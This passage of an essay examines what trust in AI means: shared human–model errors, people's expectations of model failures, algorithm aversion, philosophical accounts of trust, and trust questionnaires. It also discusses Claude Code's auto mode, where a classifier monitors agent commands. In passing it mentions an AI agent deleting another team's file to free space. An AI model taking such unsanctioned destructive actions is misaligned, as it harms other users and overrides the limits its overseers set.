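Finally, Lipton writes about where humans make mistakes, but people differ in where they make them. A model might err only where a trainee would, yet still make mistakes that a specialist would catch. It could then be worth the specialist's time to check a model that the trainee could safely leave alone.

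### Whether models err where people do

Counting shared errors isn't enough to show that a model errs like a person, because some errors will coincide by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. Two observers agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their errors are unrelated, the share of cases on which they will agree is

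*expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)*

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is how far their actual agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could:

*κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

A κ of 1 means they get exactly the same cases wrong, and 0 means their errors coincide as often as chance would predict. In the radiology example, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.836. The radiologist agrees with model A on 98% of scans, which gives a κ of 0.88, and with model B on 82%, which gives a κ of −0.10.

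Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which ten people and various neural networks sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as cars and dogs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. For pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.33 between people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. If the radiologist and a model with 80 errors had a κ of 0.07, they would share about 14 errors. With a κ of 0.33, they would share about 35.

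More accurate networks didn't make more human-like mistakes on these pictures or on line drawings, though they did on silhouettes. The networks' mistakes were very similar to one another's. ResNet-50, for example, had a κ of 0.71 with a network modelled on the primate visual system. If a second model replaces a human supervisor but makes the same mistakes as the first, it will miss many of them.

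Those networks are now old. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several newer types on blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted pictures, grouping the distortions by how hard people found them. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like, but those tested, such as CLIP and BLIP, are also well behind today's best. Another type, vision transformers, made the least human-like errors on mildly distorted pictures, although they were often more accurate than older networks on clear ones.

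Language models can fail on problems that look easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. They rated each problem's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person would be to fail it. The models did worse on problems that people expected to be hard, but they still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, however low. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail to add 3913 and 92.

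Later models mostly improved on the harder problems. GPT-4, for example, did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on problems of medium and high difficulty, but showed no clear improvement on easy ones. By Lipton's test, this pattern is worrying because the model makes fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors are ones a person would have avoided.

The best current models make far fewer errors on easy problems, but they still make some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They tested 18 models, asking each question six times.

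The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. So these models' errors must be concentrated on particular questions, which should make them easier to anticipate. But across all 18 models, only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Lipton's test assumes that a model gets a fixed set of cases wrong, which isn't true for questions that it answers inconsistently.

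Kelly and colleagues also had four people try each of 315 candidate questions without any tools. People were least accurate on math and algorithmic questions (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). The models scored 98% on math and algorithms and 83% on images. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest categories.

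This pattern looks more like model B than model A, but the comparison has limits. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to make models fail, so the set isn't typical of what people ask. They also compared people's scores on all the candidate questions with models' scores on the smaller set that passed their checks, so only the order of the categories means much. Category scores also give less detail than results on individual questions. Models did no better on questions that all four people solved (89%) than on questions that three of the four solved (93%).

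The models again made many of the same errors. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but most had little trouble with the other three.

Other evidence suggests that language models and people do make similar mistakes when they reason in words about everyday situations. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a problem could cause both to make mistakes. For instance, people and models could complete a sentence about soup when the right answer was "warmer", but they did badly when the soup was on the table and the right answer was "colder".

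*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared the kinds of errors that people and language models made on 56 reasoning tasks, and found that the two had similar profiles. The comparison included only tasks on which both had given at least one wrong answer, so it is little evidence of how often a model fails where people succeed. People and models could also make the same kinds of errors on different questions.

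The overlap therefore seems to depend heavily on the task. A model may make mistakes like an accountant's when it reasons about a paragraph of text, but she can't assume the same when she has it read figures off photographed receipts.

### Whether people can tell where a model will fail

Few people have data on a language model's errors, so they try it on a few things and infer what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined how people make this inference. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

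For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. They were more likely to change them after a wrong answer than after a right one, and another model could partly predict how they would change. They tended to assume that a model that failed an easy question would also fail a hard one, as a person usually would.

These assumptions can make a more capable model worse in use, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem might reasonably give it all their math. With 100 problems of each kind, it would get 200 of 300 right, or 67%. The user would trust the first model only with the 100 arithmetic problems, and it would get all of them right.

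The second model has still solved 100 more problems than the first. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the 100 wrong answers do, so Vafa and colleagues scored eight real models at different stakes. When people would use a model for anything they thought it would probably get right, GPT-4 matched their expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When they would use a model only if they were 99% sure it would be right, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379.

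The second result is weaker than it sounds. At the highest stakes, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 was only slightly worse than much smaller models. The expectations also came from a program that Vafa and colleagues trained to imitate people's judgments, and each expectation was based on a single answer. Someone who had used GPT-4 for months would presumably know it better.

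Zhou and colleagues found that people are also often bad at checking models' answers, so checking may not make up for poor expectations. When asked whether each output was correct, people often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognized as difficult. They missed few enough errors for the models to be safe to use only on easy additions and a fair range of anagrams, both of which are easy to verify. Most of the participants weren't experts, and specialists checking answers in their own field would probably do better.

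Newer models also used to decline fewer questions than older ones. Zhou and colleagues found that, in the models they tested, developers' efforts to increase helpfulness had largely replaced refusals and evasions with plausible wrong answers. This removed a useful signal, because an answer of "I don't know" shows users which case to check.

The wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* would also often be hard to spot. In about 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of their failures, Google's in 14%, and Anthropic's in 39%. Kelly and colleagues didn't record how often the models hedged when they were right, so even the more frequent hedging by Anthropic's models might not help users find the mistakes.

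### When people choose to delegate

People's willingness to delegate to a model depends only loosely on whether doing so would give the best results. In a series of experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Most people who knew nothing about the algorithm's record chose the algorithm. Those who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were much more likely to choose the human, even when they had seen the algorithm do better and even when they acknowledged that it was better on average. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who had made the same mistake.

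Lipton's test can't justify this choice. How much two forecasters' errors overlap matters only to someone who can use one to correct the other. These people had to accept all of the algorithm's forecasts or none, so they should have picked the more accurate forecaster, regardless of which forecasts it got wrong. One possible explanation is that people think an algorithm is bound to make mistakes but a human could be perfect.

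Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts. In their first study, 288 people estimated how 20 high school students had ranked on a math test, from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model was available, and everyone learned that its estimates were off by 17.5 points on average. People in three of the groups chose whether to use it or rely on their own estimates, under different rules:

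- One group had to accept the model's estimates unchanged if they used it.
- Another could move each estimate by up to 10 points.
- A third could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates completely.

People in a fourth group saw the model's estimates and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to use the model if they could modify its estimates, and they made better forecasts as a result. In a later study, the size of the changes they were allowed to make made little difference. People who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model, and were more likely to choose one again.

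A small adjustment can't fix a large error, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result for its own sake, rather than to fix the algorithm's mistakes. The same was true when the forecasts came from another person with no special expertise, so part of what looks like distrust of algorithms may be a reluctance to let anyone else make the final decision. Having the final say may also explain why the speed-dating participants in the experiments by Yin and colleagues followed a model more after learning that it had made mistakes, since they could overrule it on every date.

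Earlier research found that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. A limit of 10 points restricts how much worse they can get. If being allowed to make these limited changes persuades people to use an algorithm that forecasts better than they do, their forecasts will still be more accurate than they would have been without it, even if most of their changes are mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), by contrast, reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They point out that people already rely on algorithms to correct their spelling, choose films and find dates. Yet the belief that customers dislike algorithms is so common that companies selling algorithmic advice often present it as the work of humans.

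The two findings may be compatible. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people also preferred the algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. People also seem to value keeping the final decision, which they do when they take an algorithm's advice but not when they commit to its forecasts in advance. Liking an algorithm's advice is therefore weak evidence that a person would let it decide.

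### AI agents that act without approval

Coding agents give many people the choice of whether to let a model decide in their everyday work. Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and it originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so approving every action is a lot of work.

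An Anthropic study from February 2026 measured how often users let Claude Code act without approval for a whole session. New users did this in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Cosmic, a software company. Experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

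*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a reprint of the study, describes the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may have taken time to set up the tool the way they wanted. People who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may also stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, which would raise the average even if nobody's attitude changed.

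By the summer, many users had mostly stopped checking commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users who were asked for permission approved 97% of requests. Most commands are harmless, so this high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

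In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% of testers refused when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

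Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI system, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look risky. It blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the classifier or only the tester stopped, which is enough to work out the overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
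| Classifier allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers missed 110 of those. By Lipton's test, the classifier looks very much like model A. Adding a tester's review would have stopped at most six more commands out of 1,053.

But the classifier didn't err like a person. The testers approved so many dangerous commands that, by chance alone, they would have missed about 100 of the 116 the classifier missed, and κ for this table is only about 0.02. A model can therefore pass Lipton's test just because its supervisors are barely paying attention. Delegating might be the right response, but so might finding better supervisors or giving them fewer things to check.

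The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little reason to be careful. An engineer might look harder at a command that could delete her company's database. The figures also cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the classifier blocked safe ones. Anthropic ran the comparison and also sells the product.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and it announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Usage data will now be a weaker measure of people's willingness to delegate, because anyone who never opens the settings will count as having delegated.

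Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That fits the point that some mistakes do more harm than others, but it will help only if people review a few important decisions more carefully than the testers reviewed a long stream of small ones. There is some evidence that they do. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. However, users may have rejected some of those plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they caught a mistake.

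## Cases where the three senses disagree, and whether they are all of trust

Confidence, comfort and willingness to delegate often occur together, so people can usually manage with one word for all of them. The differences are easier to see in people who have some of these attitudes and lack others:

| | Confidence | Comfort | Willingness to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor is sure that a black box outperforms every colleague, but using it makes her uneasy | Yes | No | Could go either way |
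| An analyst is at ease with a simple scorecard that she knows is mediocre | Not that it will do well | Yes | Perhaps for minor decisions |
| An overworked clerk lets a system decide, without believing in it or understanding it | No | No | Only for lack of time |
| A pilot understands the autopilot and expects it to fly well, but the rules forbid handing over | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rules allowed it |

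The doctor could say that she trusts the black box's diagnoses but doesn't like working with it. Making her more confident may not make her comfortable. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes beginner climbers who have learned that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but still can't stop worrying about the rope halfway up a wall. They don't need more reasons to believe the rope will hold. It helps them to jump off from just above their last anchor until it bores them, then climb a little higher and start again.

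If the doctor's unease is like this, months of uneventful use might relieve it sooner than an explanation of the model would. But she might be uneasy because she doubts that the model's tests included patients like hers. In that case she isn't fully confident after all, and she should look for better evidence instead of getting used to the model.

The analyst's scorecard adds up points for a few facts about each loan applicant. Suppose it gets 70% of cases right and a better model would get 85%. If she says she trusts the scorecard, she probably means that it won't surprise her. She expects it to be right about 70% of the time, and she knows it is too harsh on self-employed people. She is confident that it will meet this modest standard because she has seen its record and read the scorecard itself. Her comfort with it could do harm if it keeps her from switching to the better model.

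The clerk accepts the system's decisions on benefit claims because he has no time to check them, so "trust" seems the wrong word for his reliance on it. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, notes that people can keep relying on something they no longer trust. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying food from the local shop after someone has poisoned food there, though they now do so anxiously. Mayer's definition also excludes the clerk, since it requires a willingness to be vulnerable that rests on a positive expectation. He has no such expectation, and claimants lose the most from a wrong decision.

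The clerk's case suggests that willingness to delegate counts as trust only when the person also has some confidence in the model's accuracy. Otherwise, it may just be resignation or indifference.

The pilot seems to trust the autopilot, even though she never hands over to it. The philosopher Kelsall argues that trusting someone roughly means believing that they would keep a commitment if one relied on them to do so. The pilot can hold a similar belief about the autopilot even if she is banned from delegating to it, so the ban needn't reduce her trust.

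Another pilot might agree with the ban because she thinks a person should answer for every landing. She would be confident in the autopilot and comfortable with it but unwilling to delegate. Her confidence is a reason to hand over control, but other considerations can outweigh it. Comparing her errors with the autopilot's, as Lipton's test does, wouldn't answer her objection, which isn't about errors.

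### Good will and commitments

Some philosophers would say that none of the three senses is really trust. Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by what happens when things go wrong. The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbors used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will. Applied to models, the argument is:

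1. To trust someone is to depend on their good will toward you.
2. A model has no good will toward anyone.
3. So people can rely on a model but can't trust it.

Nguyen credits the philosopher Onora O'Neill with a well-known counterexample to the first premise. A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor is professional, without expecting good will.

On Baier's view, confidence in a model is like the confidence Kant's neighbors had in his regular habits, and comfort is only a feeling about something one relies on. Willingness to delegate comes closest to trust, because Baier analyzes trust as letting someone look after a thing one values, usually with some discretion about how to do it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple exceeds what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant it kindly. The AI agent that deleted another team's file to free up space overstepped similarly. People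 who give agents this discretion do nearly everything Baier describes, but they don't depend on the agent's good will.

Katherine Hawley also separated trust from reliance, but argued that the difference was commitment rather than good will, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains that to trust people to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it.

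If we add the premise that models don't make commitments, it follows that nobody can trust or distrust a model. A doctor who says she distrusts a black box would then mean only that she doesn't rely on it. All three senses could still describe her attitudes to the model, but none of those attitudes would be trust.

The commitment may belong to someone else, though. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley gives the example of a leaking tent. Resenting the tent makes no sense, but campers might reasonably resent the person who promised to mend it.

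Others think that a model can have obligations of its own. *Beyond the algorithm* describes Simion and Kelp's account, in which an AI's obligations come from its functions, including what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. On this account, an AI is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to fulfil these obligations. All three senses could then be about trust, provided that the person expects the model to do what it is for. But it is odd to say that a scorecard owes anyone an accurate score. "Obligation" may just mean the standard people use to judge whether the scorecard works.

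Ordinary speech also counts against the claim that people can't trust objects. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics of this kind of account, notes that people think they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbor's battered one. Anyone who thinks that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and that cars can't betray people, has to explain why so many people make this mistake. That is a fair demand, but it may not be hard to meet, since people also say that a car wants to pull to the left without believing that it has desires.

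### Ryan's argument that people can only rely on AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the distinction directly to AI. Ryan objects to guidelines from a European Commission expert group that called for AI technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organizations behind it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Trust involves confidence that someone will do something, a belief that they are competent to do it, and vulnerability to what they do.
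2. It also involves the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that the other party will act out of good will or a normative commitment to the relationship.
3. AI can meet the conditions in step 1.
4. AI can't act out of good will because it feels nothing, and it can't have a normative commitment because nobody can hold it morally responsible.
5. So people can rely on AI but can't trust it.

Some theories of trust leave out the conditions in step 2 and treat trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do. Ryan accepts that people can have this attitude toward AI, but calls it reliance. To show why, Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will treat them well, but it would be strange to say that they trust him.

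The example is persuasive about people but may not carry over to tools. The women withhold trust because they know the employer has bad motives, which might show if the law changed. A tool that reads scans has no motives. It could still fail when conditions change, but that is a reason to have less confidence in its performance.

Ryan's argument also covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Today's language models handle a much wider range, but this alone doesn't refute step 4, which depends on whether a system has feelings and can bear responsibility.

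Ryan's account includes confidence under another name, since step 1 describes something close to it. It also includes willingness to delegate, as a readiness to rely. Comfort is not among the conditions, and someone could meet all of them while feeling uneasy.

Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to think of it as human and could let companies shift responsibility onto their products. These practical concerns are reasons to be careful about what we call trustworthy, but they don't show that people's attitude toward a model differs from trust.

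### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen accepts that people can trust one another in ways that require good will or commitment, but argues that there is another kind of trust:

1. People can rely on something while questioning it, or they can rely on it with its reliability out of mind.
2. The unquestioning attitude is more than mere reliance, because people react to its failure with something like betrayal.
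3. People can take this attitude toward objects.
4. So people can trust objects.

Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests each step, whereas on a pavement they walk without thinking about it. People who have been through earthquakes sometimes describe feeling betrayed by the ground, though they still have to stand on it. Similarly, after another driver hit his car head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of the average driver, but he could no longer stop worrying about them.

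Nguyen describes trusting X to do something as having "an attitude of not questioning" that X will do it. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do it and to turn aside questions about whether to accept this. Strong enough evidence can still overcome both dispositions. Nguyen compares the attitude to a resolution, which a person doesn't reopen for every small reason. Nobody has time to check everything, so people need to be able to take some things for granted.

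Someone can trust a model while knowing that it makes mistakes. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how often memory fails but doesn't question her own memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, a radiologist might know that her software misses one bleed in 50 and still accept each result without questioning it, whether or not she should.

Nguyen argues that an object's failure can feel like betrayal because trust makes the object part of how a person thinks and acts. People can feel betrayed by their own failing memory, though it never promised them anything. A phone calendar can play a similar role for someone who follows its entries without question.

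The second step seems the weakest. Nguyen says he would be annoyed if his bookshelf collapsed, but wouldn't feel betrayed, because the shelf isn't integrated into his activity in the way his car or laptop is. But most people don't question their bookshelves either. If so, an unquestioning attitude isn't enough to produce a sense of betrayal, which also depends largely on integration. Nguyen is confident that the attitude exists but more tentative about the details, so the account could be revised.

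In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) also thinks that people can trust objects, but treats trust as a basic stance people need before they can form justified beliefs, rather than as reliance with good will or commitment added.

Of the three senses, willingness to delegate is closest to Nguyen's kind of trust, because both involve not checking. But a manager who hands a task to a model and then worries about it all evening doesn't trust it in this sense. The clerk doesn't trust the system either, because he doesn't accept that its decisions are right. Confidence can give people reasons to stop questioning, but as the climbers found, it may not make them stop. Comfort is close to the settled state of mind that Nguyen describes, but it depends on a feeling of understanding, while people who trust the ground have usually never thought about how it holds them up.

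So this kind of trust doesn't require interpretability. An explanation beside every output might even hinder it by inviting the user to assess each one. That could be good, since Nguyen also warns against adopting new technology too readily. Google can change how its search engine works without users noticing, and a user who has stopped asking questions may carry on as before. The same could happen when a developer updates a model.

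If Baier, Hawley and Ryan are right, we could avoid the word "trust" by calling confidence a prediction about a tool, comfort a feeling about it, and delegation a decision to rely on it. It would still be worth asking whether interpretability helps with each of them. But people could then reasonably blame only a person or an organization when a model fails.

### Trust in the people behind a model

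Shen separates a person's trust in an AI from what he calls human-AI-human trust, which arises when someone else controls the AI. It involves three relationships: the user's trust in the AI, the developer's trust in it, and the trust between the user and the developer. Shen compares this to nations with nuclear weapons, where one country may fear another's weapons because it has no doubt that they work.

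The developer and the user may also disagree about the AI itself. In Shen's example, a developer releases a product that acts with little human oversight because they think it is accurate and fair. A user agrees that it is accurate but doubts that it is fair, and would prefer more oversight. The user can't change the amount of oversight, so they don't use the product. Evidence about its fairness might change the user's mind, but more evidence of its accuracy wouldn't.

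Even confidence in a model's accuracy can depend on trust in its makers, because they often supply the test results. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that a developer reported its tests honestly. If the developer did, the hospital puts the chance that the software will meet its contract at 95%. If not, it puts the chance at 50%. Its overall confidence is

*0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%*

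Now suppose the hospital learns that the developer hid bad results for another product, and lowers its estimate of the developer's honesty from 90% to 50%. Its confidence in the software falls to 72.5%, though neither the software nor the published results have changed. The hospital could depend less on the developer by testing the software on its own scans.

Ryan thinks trust belongs with the makers of AI. eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms, but they can trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud. If an algorithm harms someone, the people who failed to prevent the harm have broken that trust, however independently the algorithm made its decision.

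This moves the problem if companies can't be trusted in the full sense either. Hawley doesn't rule out that groups could be trustworthy, but argues that we lose little by judging them only on their reliability, whereas for individuals the difference between trustworthiness and reliability matters morally. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that an account of trust based on commitments can distinguish trusting a group from relying on it. This seems right for at least some cases. If a company promises not to train its models on a hospital's scans and then does so, the hospital can complain that the company broke its promise, as well as that it predicted the company's behavior wrongly.

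But trust in a model is more than trust in its makers. Nguyen points out that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope mainly wants to know whether it is still sound after years of use, not what the manufacturer intended. Similarly, a hospital may think highly of a developer and still doubt that its model will work on images from an older scanner. The developer may not know either, especially if it doesn't fully understand how the model works.

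The public also seems to distinguish trust in AI from trust in its makers. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports on surveys in Europe and the US in which people were wary of AI and trusted its makers even less. People can have different reasons for each attitude. For example, someone may expect a chatbot to answer most questions correctly but doubt that the company will keep her conversations private.

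## Measuring trust by asking people

Surveys like the ones in Europe and the US ask people whether they trust AI, and most researchers measure trust the same way. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of studies of trust in AI use questionnaires.

Questionnaires and interviews measure stated trust, which is how much people say they trust a model. Researchers infer demonstrated trust from how people act when something depends on their choice, such as whether a radiologist changes her reading of an image after seeing the software's. People can have high stated trust and low demonstrated trust, or the reverse.

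### How questionnaires work

A single-item measure is one question, such as "Overall how much do you trust the system?" It is quick, but each person has to decide what "trust" means. A multi-item scale averages the answers to several related questions, so the result depends less on how people interpret any one of them.

A scale's reliability is how consistent its results are. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer the items in similar ways. If there are *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r*, the standardized version is

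*α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.92. Researchers generally consider anything above 0.8 good.

The factor structure is how the items group together. If people who agree with one item in a group tend to agree with the others, researchers often infer that a single underlying attitude, or factor, explains their answers.

A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to. For example, scores on a valid trust scale should fall when people see a model fail. A scale can be reliable without being valid, since a dozen questions about a model's speed would probably have a high alpha but wouldn't measure trust.

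### Two common scales

The most popular trust scale in AI research predates most of the AI systems it is used to study. Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) developed it for automated systems in general. They found clusters of words that people associate with trust and turned them into 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

Five of the statements are negative, describing the system as deceptive, underhanded or harmful, or the user as suspicious or wary of it. The other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system." Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust and concluded that they were two ends of a single dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores for the negative statements and average all 12.

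Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues reviewed existing scales in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and assembled eight items, each rated from 1 to 5, for studies of explanations. Most of the items come from a scale for drivers learning to use cruise control. One, "I am wary of the [tool]," comes from Jian's scale, which Hoffman and colleagues criticized. They thought its first four statements seemed to measure the same thing and found it unclear what integrity would mean for a machine.

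They argued that their scale must be reliable because its items resemble those of scales that had tested well. But reliability depends on how people answer a particular set of items together, so a new selection of items needs its own test.

### What the items measure

The items below come from these two scales and one other. The supplement to Vereschak and colleagues' survey, *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reprints several trust questionnaires, including one Jennifer Ross developed in 2008 for a search-and-rescue task.

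| Item | Scale | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| "The system is reliable." | Jian and colleagues | Confidence |
| "I like using the system for decision making." | Hoffman and colleagues | Comfort at most, since people can like a system they don't understand |
| Trust in "Teammate A" to do the task in future "without being monitored" | Ross | Willingness to delegate, mixed with confidence |
| Feeling "safe" that relying on the tool will give the right answers | Hoffman and colleagues | Confidence mixed with ease |
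| "I am wary of the system." | Jian and colleagues | Could be a lack of any of the three |
| "The [tool] is efficient in that it works very quickly." | Hoffman and colleagues | None of the three |

A radiologist might be wary of her software because it misses bleeds, because she can't understand it, or because she thinks a person should check every scan. If she were asked only whether she is wary, she would give the same answer in each case. Neither Jian's scale nor Hoffman's includes a direct question about whether people would let the model make decisions without checking them, so a high score on either is weak evidence that they would.

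Two studies of "trust" can therefore reach different results without either being wrong. Suppose a hospital buys faster computers, and the radiologists' rating of the software's speed rises from 2 to 5 while their other opinions of it stay the same. Their average on Hoffman's scale rises by 3 ÷ 8, or about 0.4 points. Their score on Jian's scale doesn't change, because none of its items is about speed.

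Suppose people hear a rumor that the developer hides bad results. The rumor would probably change their scores on Jian's scale more than on Hoffman's, because five of Jian's 12 items concern suspicion or harm, compared with only one of Hoffman's eight.

Some trust scales include questions about understanding, so an explanation that helps people understand a system will almost certainly raise its "trust" score. Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust Scale (2000) has 25 items, five of which are about understanding, such as "It is easy to follow what the system does." If an explanation raised people's answers to those five items by one point each and changed nothing else, their average would rise by 0.2. A researcher could then report that the explanation had increased trust when it had only made the system easier to follow. Researchers testing whether understanding leads to trust need to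 measure the two separately.

### One score or two

Scharowski and colleagues tested Jian's scale on AI in an online experiment with 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car, and the AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that the sky was brown and that 50 was bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian.

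People completed the questionnaire after each video. These are their average scores, from 1 to 7:

| | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good car | Bad car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trust items | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Five distrust items | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |

The scale clearly distinguished good AI from bad. But a model with a single factor fit the answers poorly, and one with separate factors for trust and distrust fit better, though still not well by every measure. RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06, fell from 0.157 with one factor to 0.103 with two. The comparative fit index, which should be at least 0.95, rose from 0.887 to 0.952.

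The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, much weaker than the near-perfect negative correlation in the original study. Positive feelings also correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

If trust and distrust are separate, a single score can hide the difference between someone who has hardly any opinion of a chatbot and someone who both trusts and distrusts it strongly. Suppose someone who has never used a chatbot answers 1 to all 12 items because they have no reason to trust or distrust it. With the negative items reversed, their average is 3.5. Someone else finds the chatbot excellent for writing poems but has caught it inventing references. They average 5 on the trust items and 6 on the distrust items before reversal, for an overall score of 3.75.

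A combined score can also misrepresent the effect of an explanation. If an explanation lowered distrust from 4 to 2 and left trust at 4, the combined score would rise by 0.83. Researchers would report more trust, though people had only become less suspicious. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting the two averages separately and never combining them.

However, the two factors may come from the wording. All the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive, and some people misread negative statements or answer them carelessly. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that theory and the two factors' different links with mood support a real distinction. But the mood questionnaire also has separate positive and negative words, so the same answering habits could have affected both questionnaires. A better test would add negative items about performance,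 such as "The system often makes mistakes", and positive items about intent, such as "The system is honest", to see whether answers group by wording or by meaning.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) also found two factors in Jian's scale but kept the single score. They suggest that the reversed items could have produced the two factors, or that both factors could reflect a broader attitude of trust. They also argue that the scale's high alpha, 0.94 or more, is a sign that its items measure something similar.

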